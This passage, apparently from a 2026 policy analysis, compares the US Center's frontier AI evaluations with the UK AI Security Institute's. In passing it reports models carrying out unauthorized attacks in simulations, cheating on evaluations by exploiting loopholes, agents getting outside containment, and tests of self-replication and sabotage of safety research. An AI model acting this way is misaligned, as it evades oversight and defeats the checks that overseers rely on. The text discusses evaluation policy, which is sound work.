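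The Center's findings have led to fixes, as with ChatGPT Agent. The government's June restrictions on Anthropic's models show that officials can affect a release, but those restrictions reportedly had little to do with the Center's evaluations. NIST doesn't appear to have published a level of cyber, biological or chemical capability at which a developer should delay a release or add safeguards. The June executive order provides for a cyber threshold, but the benchmarks behind it are classified.

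### The Center and the UK institute

The UK institute publishes much more than the Center about frontier models. Between the joint Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July and 26 October 2026, it published nine blog posts. One reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, two were about biology, and another examined why Mythos 5 had misbehaved in July. The Center doesn't appear to have published an assessment of any model in those three months.

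The UK work also covers more of the severe risks. AISI has tested whether models can copy themselves to other computers and whether they would sabotage AI safety research, both of which are relevant to loss of human control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on chemistry, biology, cyber and autonomy over time. For example, the success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% in late 2023 to above 40%. NIST has not published a similar report of the Center's results on American models.

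The difference is partly due to funding, since the Center has perhaps an eighth to a sixth of the UK institute's budget. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) claims that the institute's testing team is the largest in any government-backed AI body. The difference is also partly due to a decision by officials, who reportedly told the Center in June to stop publishing model assessments.

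The UK institute has also been more open about its mistakes. In its incident report, it admitted it had been too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access as models improved. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Inside AI Policy that the lessons it drew were "good" (*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Center may have had no such incident, or may have kept one private.

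This openness lets companies act on findings they might never hear about if the results were classified. When the Zero Energy results came out, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses and to treat cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A company that reads this advice can, for example, take an old system offline.

Classified American work could make the comparison less lopsided. The government could have a range harder than Zero Energy without the public knowing. The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence about how hard the American tests are or how much effort goes into elicitation. It is stronger evidence about how much the work helps other evaluators, because a private evaluator can't copy a containment method it isn't allowed to read about.

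The two bodies also work together, which gives the Center some of the benefit of the UK institute's larger staff. Besides the Kimi K3 test, they took part in a large competition to find attacks on AI agents, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes.

### Is general measurement science the right base?

Kratsios told Congress in January that NIST would contribute most by developing the science of measuring models. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol support his view well. METR had a frontier model and a well-known test, but it couldn't get a usable number without a reliable way to handle cheating. CAISI's *Background* says that when a model can exploit a loophole, an evaluation may not measure what its designers think it does. This applies equally to bioweapons tests and customer-service tests.

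General methods also have many more potential users. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on simple tasks such as booking a flight. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that legitimate security concerns slow the adoption of agents at many institutions, and that strong standards and clear guidance would speed it up. Work on agent hijacking could help both a benefits agency and an evaluator of frontier models.

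The case against relying on this work is that it has been slow and has mostly avoided severe risks. None of the consortium's task groups focuses mainly on cyberattacks or loss of control, and the first AITE tests are about images. Meanwhile, models solved Zero Energy about eight months after first completing The Last Ones. Even a perfect guide to benchmarks wouldn't have produced a harder cyber range or kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face.

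Both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different needs. Measurement science is the right base for detecting cheating, reporting uncertainty and deciding what a score means, and NIST is good at it. But better statistics won't supply early access, which depends on agreements with developers, or containment, which is a security engineering problem. Somebody with authority also has to decide what a finding means for a release. The Center's quick work on cheating suggests that the slowness comes more from how NIST publishes the science than from the science itself.

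With a small budget, NIST should probably have the Information Technology Laboratory continue the general methods while the Center concentrates on hard tasks, isolation and transcript review. Sharing ranges with the UK institute would save months of work, but it would make the United States dependent on another government for some of its national-security tests. A flaw in a shared range, like the setup error in Zero Energy, would also leave both countries with the same blind spots.
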